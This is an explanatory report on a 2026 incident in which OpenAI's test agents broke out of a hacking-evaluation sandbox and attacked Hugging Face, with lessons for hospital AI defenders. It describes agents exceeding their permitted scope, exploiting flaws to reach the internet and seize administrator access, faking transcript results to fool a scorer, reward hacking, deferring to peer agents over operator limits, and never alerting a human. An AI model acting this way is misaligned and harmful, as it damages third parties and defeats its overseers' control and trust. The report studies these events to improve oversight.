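OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a separate account the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their independence was limited because OpenAI set the period they could examine, could remove non-public information, and had blocked access to the main model, so they could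 not run it. They also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions forbid any other method. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

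Some of the tasks were impossible, because the known flaw gave no route to the flag. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for another way and found one in a shared store from which all the agents downloaded software. They could leave notes for each other there, and they could reach the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the store.

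Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They also copied private data and four private code repositories.

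OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate every flag without hacking anything, but they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the calculated flags instead of attacking another company.

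### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. The technical report gives the dates.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the store |
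| 27 June | A monitor detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The store had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitor detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

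On 27 June, people were fully on the loop. They had seen the agents' behaviour, identified its source and had the power to stop it, but judged that they did not need to. When the store crashed a week later, responders had already found the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

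OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face either. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done while responding to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) picks out this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

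Stopping the agents did not undo what they had set up. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found a key left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the store. OpenAI reported that the research models were shut down by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. These events show the practical need for Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutdown should end an agent's influence. If the hospital stops its defender, it also has to cancel every password the defender held and check for accounts the defender created.

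### What the agents' reasoning shows

Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

A few agents had scruples that affected what they did but seldom kept them out of the attack. One called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, which it had the power to do. When one agent proposed politely emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

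No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found that at most six considered doing so. One noted that there was no user to notify, and another noted that reporting was not its task. None looked for a way to alert anyone.

The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. Many ran experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer proceeded. Agents also passed their notes to others with more time left, so the work continued after their own runs ended. This can still fit the argument from instrumental goals, in which an agent values staying on only as a means to its goals. An operator can stop any member of such a group without resistance and still not stop the project.

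The agents also gave each other orders. They developed conventions for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These controls worked inconsistently. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Still, agents often respected another agent's veto while disregarding OpenAI's limits.

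At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands or results. The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely mentioned hiding anything from people in their reasoning. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, yet Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Either the monitors read a different record or OpenAI's assurance is too strong. A hospital should therefore also record its defender's actions on the machines the defender acts on, in a log the defender cannot edit.

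Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that the research model probed its surroundings more as training went on and sometimes earned a reward by doing so. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time, and received the reward. *Instrumental Choices* also found that blocking routes led to more shortcuts.

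### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a defence that relied heavily on AI. A language model separated real signals from everyday noise in the security alerts, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It reported the attack to the police before anyone knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

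The attack ran over a weekend, with about 46 hours between the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server and the last action that investigators recovered. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they didn't before. A person who answered such an alert on the Saturday could have acted well before the agents had their 13 hours. The attack therefore supports prompt human attention more than it supports a defender that acts alone, though a defender allowed to disconnect a single server might have contained it sooner.

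Analysing the attack was harder because leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests. The requests contained the attackers' commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

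The team used this model to reconstruct about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, and the model helped decipher most of them. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The episode shows that restricting capability can hinder defenders. The people investigating the attacking agents had to work around another provider's safeguards, while the agents were running without OpenAI's. OpenAI's filters also obstructed the analysis by Wijk and colleagues, who describe OpenAI's decision to switch the filters off for them as crucial.

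There are still good reasons to have the filters. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' activity in the hacking test as unsafe, and Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The filters classified requests by their content, which looks much the same whether someone is carrying out an attack or studying it. Wijk and colleagues were different because OpenAI knew who they were. Organisations could arrange the same kind of verified access before they need it.

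Hugging Face also had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself, which many hospitals lack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to plan their forensic tools around this problem. A hospital whose defender depends on a hosted model should test before an attack whether the model will read real malware, since a refusal during one would leave the hospital without automated defence or a quick investigation.

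### Other incidents of 2026

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count does not show how often agents behave this way, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

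In 122 runs of its own cyber tests, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one in 12. At that rate, a hospital that gave its defender one comparable job a day would see violations about every 12 days. The rate may be very different for defensive work, but even a much lower one would matter to an organisation that runs its defender all year. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that this incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

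Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations were misconfigured, and an agent told to attack a practice target may not recognise that it is breaking into a real company. This case is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than the OpenAI one.

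OpenAI caught a later problem before release. It shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This time OpenAI treated a warning as a reason to stop, which its staff had not done on 27 June. The decision applied only to that version, however, and by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

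### Bad behaviour or badly run tests?

These events can be read as agents outmanoeuvring their operators. OpenAI says its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the METR report's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, instead emphasises poor control and ownership of the tests.

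Much of the record supports Martin. OpenAI had given many separate agents the same login to the same store, set them tasks that nobody could solve, and resumed testing two days after discovering that the store had been taken over. Part of its plan to prevent a recurrence is to decide which teams must respond to such an incident and who may pause a test. If OpenAI had already decided this, it might have stopped the agents in June.

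The agents defeated software controls, some of them through previously unknown flaws, and often reasoned about evading automated checks. But they made little effort to deceive OpenAI's staff, who noticed them several times and let the tests continue.

Better control, such as a stronger sandbox, would have made the agents' attack fail, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. They understood that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, which is evidence against malice but doesn't show that it respected limits.

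A later OpenAI experiment suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their circumstances. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that customers use, the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell by more than 99%. Clearer wording had a similar effect in the shutdown tests. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it was testing its own product after an embarrassing failure, so an outside group should repeat the experiment before a hospital relies on the result.

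Martin's reading best explains why the attack succeeded, but the agents' conduct matters more to anyone deploying a defender. A hospital cannot sandbox its defender, because the defender needs real permissions on the real network. It therefore starts with much of the access that OpenAI's agents had to break out to get.

### What carries over to a defender

The rates in these incidents are weak evidence of how often defensive systems would exceed their authority. Most of the agents were being tested on their attack skills, with safeguards turned off and instructions to break into something. A defensive system gets different instructions, and its developers can leave on at least the safeguards that don't block its work.

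A hospital's AI defender could easily face the same pressure that drove OpenAI's agents. Keeping every intruder out may be as impossible as the tasks those agents couldn't solve, and a persistent defender might respond by using an engineer's password or changing a supplier's computer. The hospital should give its defender a way to report that it is stuck and count such a report as an acceptable result.

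Agents that share a channel need rules about whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's agents treated messages from unknown senders as assignments, and one discovery posted on the board redirected hundreds of them within hours. The same problem could arise in Britain's Cyber Shield. A hospital's security agent should treat a warning from another organisation's agent as information about an attack, never as permission to exceed its own authority, even if many other agents are already acting on it.

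OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. The 30-minute rule would have reversed the decision of 27 June, because doubt would have been a reason to stop. It is a good rule for a test, where a needless pause wastes only some computing time. But a hospital that switched off its defender after every unexplained alert would let intruders disarm it simply by causing an alert and waiting. The hospital could still adopt the 30-minute limit if the defender went into the holding state, instead of switching off fully, while the engineer investigated.
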